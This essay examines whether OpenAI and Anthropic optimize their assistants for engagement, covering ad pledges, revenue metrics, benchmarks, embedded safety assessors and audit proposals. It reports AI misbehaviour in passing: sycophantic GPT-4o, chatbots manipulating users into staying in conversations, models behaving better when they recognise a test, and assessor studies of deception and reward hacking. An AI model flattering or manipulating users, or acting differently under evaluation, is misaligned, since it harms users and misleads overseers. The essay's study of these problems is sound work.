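Proof that OpenAI had broken its promise would have to come from inside the company, because rising use alone would not show it. The most convincing proof would be a decision in which time spent conflicted with something else OpenAI says it values. Suppose an A/B test compared two equally accurate and equally popular versions, one of which let people finish their tasks 10% sooner. Rejecting the faster version because it shortened sessions would be a clear breach. A bonus tied to minutes of use would also be a clear breach.

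No such document has become public. Outsiders learned about such decisions at Facebook and Instagram from Haugen's documents and from lawsuits, years after the companies made them. OpenAI could let outside assessors read its launch reviews much sooner, but the January principles do not provide for that.

If a breach came to light, a state could use the January statement to argue that OpenAI had deceived its users. The states' case against Meta in Oakland was similarly largely about what the company had told the public. The statement's narrow wording would help OpenAI's defense, because a target for daily users alone would not make it false.

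### OpenAI's best case

OpenAI's strongest argument for advertising is that it pays for free access. Asad Awan, who helps lead OpenAI's work on ads, said on the company's podcast that the alternative was a free version that cuts people off after a few questions, according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Altman made the same point more combatively after Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots. He wrote that more people use ChatGPT for free in Texas than use Claude in the United States, AIChief reports.

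Under the February terms, free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. OpenAI offers this option to cover its costs, not to limit engagement, but someone who wanted to use ChatGPT less could choose it for the lower daily limit.

OpenAI also argues that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. An assistant that dragged out those tasks would annoy them, and a rival could finish the job faster. This argument is persuasive for tasks with an obvious end, but much less so for people who want company, as many of the users who protested GPT-4o's removal did.

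Awan said disputes are settled by putting user trust first, then user value, advertiser value and finally revenue. An ad would fail the trust test, he said, if it was so well chosen that the buyer wondered whether the phone had been listening, even if the buyer liked the product. He also said that the model has no information about which ad is on display. Like Google's separation of ads from search results, this protects answers from advertisers but doesn't prevent managers from setting goals for how much people use ChatGPT.

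Ads are bound to reduce some people's trust a little, so a company that followed Awan's ranking strictly could not run any. OpenAI must therefore decide how much lost trust is acceptable. It decides using internal measures of trust, which it described in March and August only as encouraging or strong.

Lost trust could cost OpenAI more than a breach would bring in. EconoTimes put ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annualized $3 billion after Cyber Monday. If breaking the promise raised that by 5%, OpenAI would gain $150 million a year. Even if all 100 million subscribers were on Go, the $8-a-month plan, OpenAI would lose slightly more than that if 1.6% of them left for a year. By the inequality *g* < *q* × *C*, that loss is enough to deter a breach that is certain to be discovered. If the chance of discovery were one in ten, OpenAI would have to expect about 16% of subscribers to leave for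 the loss to deter it.

That many people probably would not leave. ChatGPT grew from 800 million weekly users to 1.2 billion in about a year, while OpenAI faced wrongful death lawsuits and introduced ads. Bad publicity clearly did not stop the growth, although the growth has many causes and paying users may be quicker to leave than free users. Subscribers on the more expensive plans do not see the ads.

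Reece (2026), a blogger writing the day Simo published the principles, thought that a company making money from ads would find it hard not to optimize for more of them. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its advertising, has a similar worry. Awan replied that OpenAI has several sources of revenue, so advertising will never be its only incentive. That is true so far, as ads bring in $3 billion a year, about 6% of the company's revenue. But a company that falls short of its revenue target will look for growth in all its businesses, including advertising.

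### Revenue becomes the main measure

On December 3, 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sent staff a memo replacing weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main metric. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report of the memo. Time-discounted revenue includes money expected in the future, but gives it less weight the longer the company has to wait for it. At an illustrative discount rate of 20% a year, $100 expected in one year counts as $83, and $100 expected in five years counts as $40.

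Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs another step before it turns into revenue. He asked employees to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, and he expected this to bring closer scrutiny of its business figures.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the same day that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Revenue ended November at an annual rate of about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. That implies a target of roughly $62 billion and a shortfall of about $12 billion, four times the size of its whole advertising business at its holiday peak. OpenAI also expects to spend $45 billion more in cash this year than it takes in. Its spokesperson answered that enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, on an annualized basis, and that advertising was growing rapidly.

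The new measure does not break the promise about time spent, and it may help users in one respect. Someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours without paying or clicking on an ad counts as a weekly user but costs OpenAI money. Staff responsible for revenue have less reason to keep that person using ChatGPT than staff responsible for user numbers. OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users, however, according to a person familiar with the matter.

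The effect on welfare features is more worrying. An employee who proposes a stronger break reminder must now consider how it would affect revenue, much as Instagram's staff had to consider the app's core metrics. In January OpenAI promised to put trust and user experience before revenue, and in August it still called protecting trust its "North Star". Three months later, Brockman used that term for revenue in his memo.

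The two positions can be reconciled. Brockman called revenue the most important *business* metric, so trust could still rank above business. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". But once OpenAI is a public company, investors will see its revenue every quarter, while its measures of trust will stay private unless it publishes them.

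The memo also gave most projects less time to prove themselves. Brockman wrote that two years is "an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for closer to six months. Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications reduced use at first but had increased it after a year. At a 20% annual discount rate, a gain one year away keeps more than four-fifths of its value, so discounting alone would not have ended a project like that. A six-month limit could have, because the project might still have looked like a loss when managers judged it. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term investments, naming drug development and keeping OpenAI's reasoning models at the frontier.

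## Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of advertising

On February 4, 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI announced ads for ChatGPT, Anthropic promised that its assistant, Claude, would not carry any. Anyone who opens Claude can check whether it shows ads, but a company that sells no ads can still want people to use its product more.

### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic wrote that "Claude will remain ad-free", with no sponsored links next to conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's answers, and no product placements that users did not ask for. So far Anthropic appears to have kept its word. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reported on October 26 that the company had never sold an advertisement and had no ad-supported plan.

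Anthropic's phrase "will remain" covers the future, unlike OpenAI's "do not optimize". But Anthropic added further down that if it needs to revisit its approach, it will "be transparent about our reasons for doing so". That commits it to explaining a reversal, but not to giving notice or asking users' consent. One reader commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic did not use the word "never" anywhere.

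The promise also has gaps. Anthropic did not mention apps that other companies build on its models, and those companies could show ads beside Claude's answers. Another Slashdot reader, a paying subscriber, complained of constant pop-ups for upgrades. The promise does not cover these because they promote Anthropic's own plans.

Anthropic argued that ads would give an assistant a reason to sell things as well as help. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant with ads would have a reason to look for a possible sale as well as the cause. Even ads kept apart from the answers would give the company a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude "and how often they return", though Anthropic thinks the most useful conversation may be a short one.

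Anthropic gave this only as a reason to refuse ads, so it could set a target for daily users without breaking its promise.

Anthropic conceded that opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems, but rejected them because advertising tends to expand once a company builds it into revenue targets. The history of Google's search team supports that worry. A complete ban is also easier to check than a promise to run only harmless ads, which fits Schelling's advice about observable terms.

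Shopping is a harder case. Anthropic wants Claude to find and compare products for users and to complete purchases or bookings for them, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. It did not specify whether it may take a commission. A 3% commission on a $100 pair of running shoes would bring in $3, as much as 75 ads at the illustrative 4 cents each used earlier for ChatGPT. A commission set the same for every shop would not favor any one product, but it would give Anthropic a reason to want more conversations to end in a purchase. Users would find that incentive harder to notice than a banner ad.

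### What the constitution asks of Claude

Anthropic addresses engagement more directly in Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training to explain how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic contrasts Claude with apps and media built to hold attention. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to.

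Under the constitution, Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support. This standard resembles Allcott and colleagues' distinction between addictive and merely engaging features.

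The constitution guides what Claude writes in a conversation, but it doesn't bind Anthropic as a company. Anthropic's staff decide what the app's notifications contain, when a subscriber reaches a usage limit and which version of a model to release. They also wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. Changing a finished model's behavior takes more training, but Anthropic already trains new models every few months.

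Models also do not reliably follow such documents. OpenAI had already published rules against its models flattering users when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. When Anthropic explained why it would not add advertising incentives, it acknowledged that its understanding of how models turn goals into specific behaviors "is still developing". The same uncertainty applies to the goals in its constitution.

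The constitution gives outsiders a standard to test Claude against. A researcher could say goodbye to Claude several hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps, and count the replies that try to prolong the conversation. A bad result would show that training had failed or that Anthropic had neglected it, but would not prove that anyone at the company was trying to increase use.

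### Reasons to want more use without ads

Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and metered use of its models. Businesses provide most of that revenue, but consumers still matter to the company. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, put businesses' share at 80% in June, leaving at most 20% for consumers. If that split still held in the third quarter, consumers brought in up to $3.4 billion in three months, more than ChatGPT's ads would earn in a year at their holiday rate.

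Under per-use pricing, Anthropic earns more when a customer runs more tasks. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic's revenue per task fell by as much, a customer would have to run about 67% more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount.

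So far customers have increased their use much faster than that. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier. PitchBook had contrasted Anthropic with consumer businesses, where customers stay out of habit and not because of a contract. But contracts alone could hardly produce a ninefold increase, so Anthropic's business depends on customers finding more and more work for Claude.

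Business customers have good reason to resist wasteful use because they pay for it. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. One early Anthropic investor called companies' growing awareness of their spending on Claude a risk worth monitoring. A finance department can see that a coding agent has become expensive but may struggle to tell which of the agent's steps were unnecessary.

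People with a flat subscription don't get such a bill, and Anthropic has two reasons to want them to use Claude more. As with any subscription, people who use it habitually are more likely to renew. Heavy users also reach the limits of their plan and may upgrade. In February the cheapest paid plan cost $20 a month and the next one $100, a Slashdot reader noted, so a subscriber who upgrades pays five times as much. In September Anthropic began merging Claude's chat app with Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, so that users can go from a quick question to a long job in the same conversation. Many will find this useful, but it will also use up their allowance sooner.

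Most of this pressure is to increase use at work, where extra use is less likely to harm anyone than late-night chats with an AI companion. But Anthropic's analysis found that an "appreciable portion" of conversations with Claude involve sensitive or deeply personal subjects. The promise keeps ads out of those conversations, but the company still has an interest in those users renewing their subscriptions.

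### Slower growth and a public share price

Figures from Anthropic's updated share prospectus, reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), show that the company's finances changed quickly in 2026.

| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
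| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in three months, which would still be fast for most companies. Anthropic blamed its loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

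Anthropic's spending commitments put greater pressure on the promise. They total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. While computing power is scarce, an extra hour of chat from a flat-rate subscriber is expensive, so Anthropic has reason to discourage it. Once the company has paid for capacity years ahead, that extra hour costs very little and idle machines earn nothing. Anthropic will then want to fill its data centers, and one way to do that is to serve free users and show them ads.

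Anthropic is under no immediate financial strain. Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion available in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September, and that it still made a profit before stock-based pay and the donation charges.

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The Associated Press reported that the offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that the first day's close valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors are paying for a lot of growth that has not happened yet.

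Those investors cannot vote in ads on their own. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, generally elects most of the board. But a falling share price would still hurt people inside the company, since about 5,300 employees received $2.2 billion in stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, an average of about $415,000 each.

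Anthropic could have used its October prospectus to tell investors that it had given up advertising for good. Rijo found no mention of selling ads in it, either as a plan or as something the company had renounced. Anthropic may have thought the subject irrelevant to a business that sells software. But the omission lets shareholders complain later about lost ad revenue, which they could hardly do if the prospectus had said that Claude would stay free of ads. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noticed a similar reticence about safety and thought Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for it.

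### How much Anthropic gives up

Skeptics can argue that Anthropic gave up little by promising not to advertise, because Claude never had a large consumer audience. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst, said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

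By these figures, Claude's audience is about 15% the size of ChatGPT's. If Anthropic earned as much per user from ads as ChatGPT's $3 billion annualized rate implies, ads would bring in roughly $440 million a year, or 0.65% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The true figure could be lower, since many people use Claude for work that attracts few advertisers. Either way, the skeptics are right that the promise costs Anthropic little, and keeping it so far is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep an expensive one.

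A promise can be credible even if it is cheap. Anthropic would almost certainly get caught if it ran ordinary ads, because an ad that nobody notices is worthless to the advertiser. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to keep its promise if breaking it would cost more than 0.65% of its revenue.

Anthropic made the promise more damaging to break by publicizing it widely. It bought Super Bowl commercials that mocked chatbots with ads, and Altman's angry reply brought them more attention. If Claude started showing ads, journalists and rivals would replay those commercials. Business customers, who provide most of Anthropic's revenue, might also doubt its other assurances, such as those about their data. The promise looks safe for now.

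The promise would be less secure if Claude became popular with consumers. With an audience as large as ChatGPT's, Anthropic would give up about $3 billion a year by not running ads, or 4.4% of its current revenue, and would have many more free users to pay for. Breaking the promise may also hurt Anthropic less as people forget the commercials. WhatsApp's owner waited eleven years before introducing ads.

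Investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic could instead help keep Claude free of advertising. Emarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* suggests that strong demand for Anthropic's shares may lead other AI companies to put business products ahead of consumer engagement. The shares closed up 17% on their first day and, according to Fortune, were about 45% above the offer price on December 4. As long as investors reward Anthropic for selling to businesses, its managers have little reason to copy ChatGPT.

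Google has been much more guarded about Gemini. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said the company had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. That wording leaves Google free to plan them later, as "no intention" did for WhatsApp. Google already places ads around AI-written answers in its search engine, so its position protects people only in the Gemini app.

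By the same rough method, ads in Gemini would bring in about $2.2 billion a year, and Google would not have to recruit advertisers or build a system to sell ads. But one Slashdot reader argued that Google earns so much elsewhere that it could probably offer Gemini free indefinitely. Both companies can afford to delay ads, but only Anthropic would have to take back a promise if it introduced them.

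### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic has already withdrawn a more important commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month it promised to keep Claude free of ads. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead.

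Critics answer that a promise to pause is worth having only if it holds under competition. In November the Center for AI Safety organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the February decision. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. A comment in *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a longer list of complaints, including that Anthropic's leaders broke or quietly walked back key safety commitments.

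The timing supports the critics. In its November 2 filing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, one of the thresholds the policy exists to handle. The company had given up its promise to pause only months earlier. Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts this pattern.

Kaplan's reason does not apply well to advertising. A pause by one company achieves little if the others continue, because the world may get dangerous AI almost as soon, but a company that refuses ads still gives its own users an assistant without them, even if its competitors sell ads. Anthropic would need a different excuse. It could argue that ads would expand access to Claude, which its February statement described as central to its public benefit mission. OpenAI already defends ads as the way to give more people free access.

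Anthropic has also accepted some restraint that it had not promised. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give something up, but its leaders chose the length and could end the delay when they liked.

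## What developers would have to disclose and who could check it

Users can see whether Claude carries ads, but nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can see whether staff chose a new model because users returned to it more often. The evidence would be in launch decisions, A/B test results, training rewards and the targets managers set for staff. Advertising raises the same problem. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that users cannot check whether ChatGPT's answers favor a product unless they can see how OpenAI trained the model.

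### Four kinds of internal evidence

Records of launch decisions come closest to direct proof of whether a company maximizes engagement, because they show what it chose when its measures conflicted. Instagram's refusal to turn on its break reminder by default is one example. But the company's own staff record the reasons, and a manager who wants to increase use can write that people preferred the warmer version of a chatbot. Companies can also object to disclosing launch reviews on the grounds that they discuss unreleased products and that plaintiffs would use them in lawsuits.

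A/B test results are harder to misrepresent, since software records them automatically. Over many tests, an auditor can also see which measure predicts whether a version is released. If a developer released 90% of the versions that raised daily use and 20% of those that lowered it, regardless of how satisfied users were, the auditor could conclude that use was driving the decisions without needing evidence of motives. The objection is that rivals could learn from the results which features work.

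A company could evade a check on one measure by using a closely related measure to choose between versions. Choosing whichever of five versions does best on time spent, as in the earlier example of return visits, might raise time spent by about 1.2%. If the company instead chose the version with the most messages, and the versions' effects on messages and time spent had a correlation of 0.8, time spent would still rise by about 0.9%. The company could then truthfully say it hadn't looked at time spent. An auditor therefore needs results for messages, return visits and daily users as well as time spent.

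Training rewards could show that a developer taught a model to prolong conversations, but they wouldn't reveal whether it also encouraged engagement through its choice of training data. For example, a developer could train mainly on conversations with users who came back the next day, without explicitly rewarding return visits. An auditor would therefore also have to ask how the developer selected its data. Because rewards and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, the auditor could read them on the developer's premises and publish only a conclusion.

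Staff targets are the easiest of the four to disclose. OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users takes one line to state, and so would a bonus formula. A company could publish which measures it sets targets for but keep the numbers private, so that rivals and investors don't see its forecasts. But managers can make their wishes clear without writing them down, and a revenue target can indirectly reward extra use.

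### Tests that anyone can run

Researchers can test a model's replies without the developer's help. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behavior. One kind, called user retention, is a chatbot's attempt to create a false sense of friendship. The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and used other language models to judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies showed the behavior the prompt tested for, ranging from 30% to 61% across models. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the highest rate of user retention, at 97%.

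*HumaneBench* (2025), from the group Building Humane Technology, tested 15 models on 800 realistic scenarios. Each model answered under its normal settings, then with an instruction to put people's well-being first, and then with an instruction to disregard it. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5 scored highest on long-term well-being (0.99), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.89). But nearly all the models did poorly at respecting users' attention under normal settings, for instance by encouraging someone who had been chatting for hours to continue. Two-thirds of the models became actively harmful when told to disregard well-being.

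Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are a better guide to what the tests can measure than to how today's assistants behave. The tests are still useful for comparing releases. If the share of replies that discourage people from leaving rose from 5% to 20% between two versions, outsiders would have good reason to ask the developer why.

The developer may still have an innocent explanation, as some companion apps might for their clingy farewells. A test can also miss engagement maximizing, because a company can choose whichever polite and accurate replies bring the most people back, and no benchmark would flag them. The company can also raise use through notifications, usage limits and memory, which a test of replies does not cover.

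*HumaneBench* found that a short hidden instruction changed how most of the models behaved. A developer can change such instructions overnight, after researchers have finished testing. Models may also recognize a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the limits of testing only finished models, and argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, was writing about loss of control. The argument is even stronger for engagement, because choosing what to optimize for is part of a company's procedures.

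### What OpenAI lets its assessors see

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups of "embedded assessors", who work inside the company for a time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as model alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intended), safeguards and monitoring.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
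|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model from that run, records of its behavior, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
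| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal workings |

Engagement is not among these subjects, although some of the assessors will work on related questions. Apollo is to report on what training encourages, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Either might find a reward for return visits, but neither is assigned to look for one. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published priorities for outside assessors include asking whether training rewards deception. OpenAI could extend that question to return visits with a small change in wording.

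The publication rules are looser than OpenAI's earlier ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing. The contracts treated anything assessors learned about OpenAI's business, products or customers as confidential, which would have included a target for daily users.

Under its new agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

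Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in more detail. Transluce's staff, who need OpenAI's approval, get six weeks of access from early December. OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace, but pays Transluce no fee. Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its findings unredacted.

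Two of the rules would hinder an investigation of engagement. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. When a company chooses between versions of a model, the rejected ones usually stay internal, so an assessor under this rule could not publish the comparison that showed why the company chose the version it released. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an assessor bound by Apollo's terms had heard about the "Code Orange" from the same four employees who told the Times, it would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence before publishing.

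### How the access compares with Altman's pledge

On September 12, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". OpenAI's agreements with evaluators came nine weeks later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them because OpenAI chose credible groups and nobody forced it to, but concludes that they do not meet the pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a different set of commitments, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a retreat, though he hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

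Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx added that "nobody has access to internal Slack." This is a serious gap for checking commitments on engagement, because the tone team discussed its doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o on Slack.

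OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up in early 2027. But on December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training".

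An assessor of engagement would need different access, and in some ways less. It would need launch reviews, experiment results and staff goals, but could do most of its work without copies of unreleased models, which are the hardest thing for a developer to share safely. The documents would pose little danger if they leaked, but they are commercially sensitive, and OpenAI has published no safety reason to show them to anyone.

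### Audits in Europe and OpenAI's usage data

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including those that cover addictive design. The company must give the auditor the necessary data and access to its premises. It must also publish the report, though it can remove confidential information.

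But the company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. The Act also does not forbid maximizing engagement. A platform could set a target for daily users and still pass the audit if it had properly assessed and reduced the risks. The audits would cover an AI assistant only if the European Commission designated it as a very large platform or search engine. The Commission can also demand internal data itself, as it did before criticizing TikTok's easily dismissed time limits.

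Under the name Signals, OpenAI voluntarily publishes data on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on aggregated figures from individual plans to show that people use the product more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have it. In October the company released data for researchers to download, covering 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

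Outsiders can use these figures to decide where to look. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports, using OpenAI's data, that work had fallen from 51.6% of consumer requests to 32.2%, so about two-thirds are now personal. That weakens OpenAI's argument that people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, although personal requests can have them too, such as finding a recipe.

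Usage signals cannot show why people return more often, and averages can hide changes among the heaviest users, who matter most. Suppose 99% of users spend 10 minutes a day with an assistant and 1% spend two hours. If the heavy users doubled their time to four hours, the average would rise only from 11.1 minutes to 12.3. The share of people who chat for more than three hours a day would be more informative, and publishing it would reveal no trade secret.

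### A yearly log of conflicts

To convince outsiders, a developer would have to replace its general promise with a claim that evidence could contradict. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building safety assessments this way, with evaluators trying to verify or falsify a developer's specific claims. For engagement, the developer could claim to have listed every test in which a measure of use and a measure of welfare gave conflicting results, along with what it decided.

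Suppose a developer runs 400 A/B tests of its assistant in a year. For each test, it records the change in daily users. A week later, it asks a random sample of users in each group whether they had spent about as much time with the assistant as they wanted. In 40 tests, the two measures clearly move in opposite directions. The log would include all 40, with entries like the invented ones below.

| Change tested | Daily users | Satisfied with their time | Decision |
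|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer offers to continue at the end of answers | −0.1% | +2 points | Launched |
| Warmer tone | +0.6% | −3 points | Launched |
| Break reminder after one hour instead of three | −0.8% | +4 points | Rejected |

The developer would have to disclose how much each decision affected use, as well as how many decisions favored welfare. If it had favored welfare in 12 of the 40 cases, a count alone would not reveal that it might have lost no more than 0.1% of daily users in any of them. The sizes of the effects would show roughly how much use the company was willing to give up. At Facebook, outsiders had to infer that amount from one manager's notes of a meeting with Zuckerberg.

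The simplest way to cheat would be to measure welfare badly. A company can count every user's visits, but only some users answer a survey. If about half of them are satisfied, a difference between two groups has to reach about 1.4 percentage points to be statistically significant with 10,000 answers from each group, and 4.4 points with 1,000. All three conflicts in the table would meet that threshold with the larger survey, and none would with the smaller one. A company could therefore keep such conflicts out of its log by surveying fewer people, so the rules would have to set a minimum number of answers and the wording of the question in advance.

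The company could also leave out embarrassing tests. To catch this, the auditor would get the list of all 400 tests from the software that runs them, rather than from staff, and re-examine a random 50 of the 360 that the company had not logged. The auditor would have a 94% chance of finding at least one hidden conflict if there were 18, but only a 45% chance if there were four. A dishonest company would hide the few conflicts that mattered most, so the auditor should also check every change that reached a large share of users, including any launched without a test.

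Even a 45% chance of discovery would be a large improvement. By the inequality *g* < *q* × *C*, a loss of just over $333 million would then deter a developer that stood to gain $150 million a year from a breach. If the chance were 10%, the loss would have to exceed $1.5 billion.

The public version could appear six months late and describe each change only in general terms, as the table does. Rivals would learn little from it that they could not find out by testing their own products. The auditor would see everything and could adopt Apollo's rule that a company may not remove a finding just because it is unfavorable.

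Legal risk is a harder objection to answer. The log would list, with dates, each time a company launched a change it knew left users less satisfied, and plaintiffs would ask for it at once. A company could protect itself by measuring welfare less often, but its staff would then know less about the harm. A voluntary log would therefore appeal most to developers with little to record, and a legal duty to keep one would have to include a duty to measure welfare.

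## Company structure, incentives and law that could bind a developer

An audit deters a developer only if somebody can act on what the auditor finds. A director, a large shareholder, a paying customer or a state attorney general might be able to, but most people who use ChatGPT or Claude can only complain or leave.

### What a public benefit corporation owes its users

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must weigh shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

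Someone who talks to Claude for hours a day is plausibly one of the people materially affected by the company's conduct, but that person cannot sue over how the company balances competing interests. Delaware law allows only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company to bring such suits. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, that is about 24,000 shares, so even a small fund could qualify.

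Winning would be much harder, because directors meet their duty if they were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgment would approve. A board that set a target for daily users could easily pass that test by reasoning that more people would then benefit from AI. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but Delaware does not require it to publish the report or have anyone check it. Since 2020, a company can also drop the status by an ordinary majority vote, unless its charter demands more.

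The law therefore permits a developer to give up revenue for its users' sake but doesn't require it to. Even permission matters, because in 2010 a Delaware court ruled that Craigslist's controlling owners could not use a shareholder rights plan to protect a policy of not maximizing the company's value for its stockholders.

### Craigslist and Etsy under pressure from investors

Craigslist, a classified ads website, ran most ads for free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, did not want to earn more from it. eBay owned 28.4% of Craigslist and in 2007 launched a competing site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster, who owned the rest, responded with measures that would dilute eBay's stake and stop it from taking control, even after the two men died. They said they were protecting Craigslist's culture of public service.

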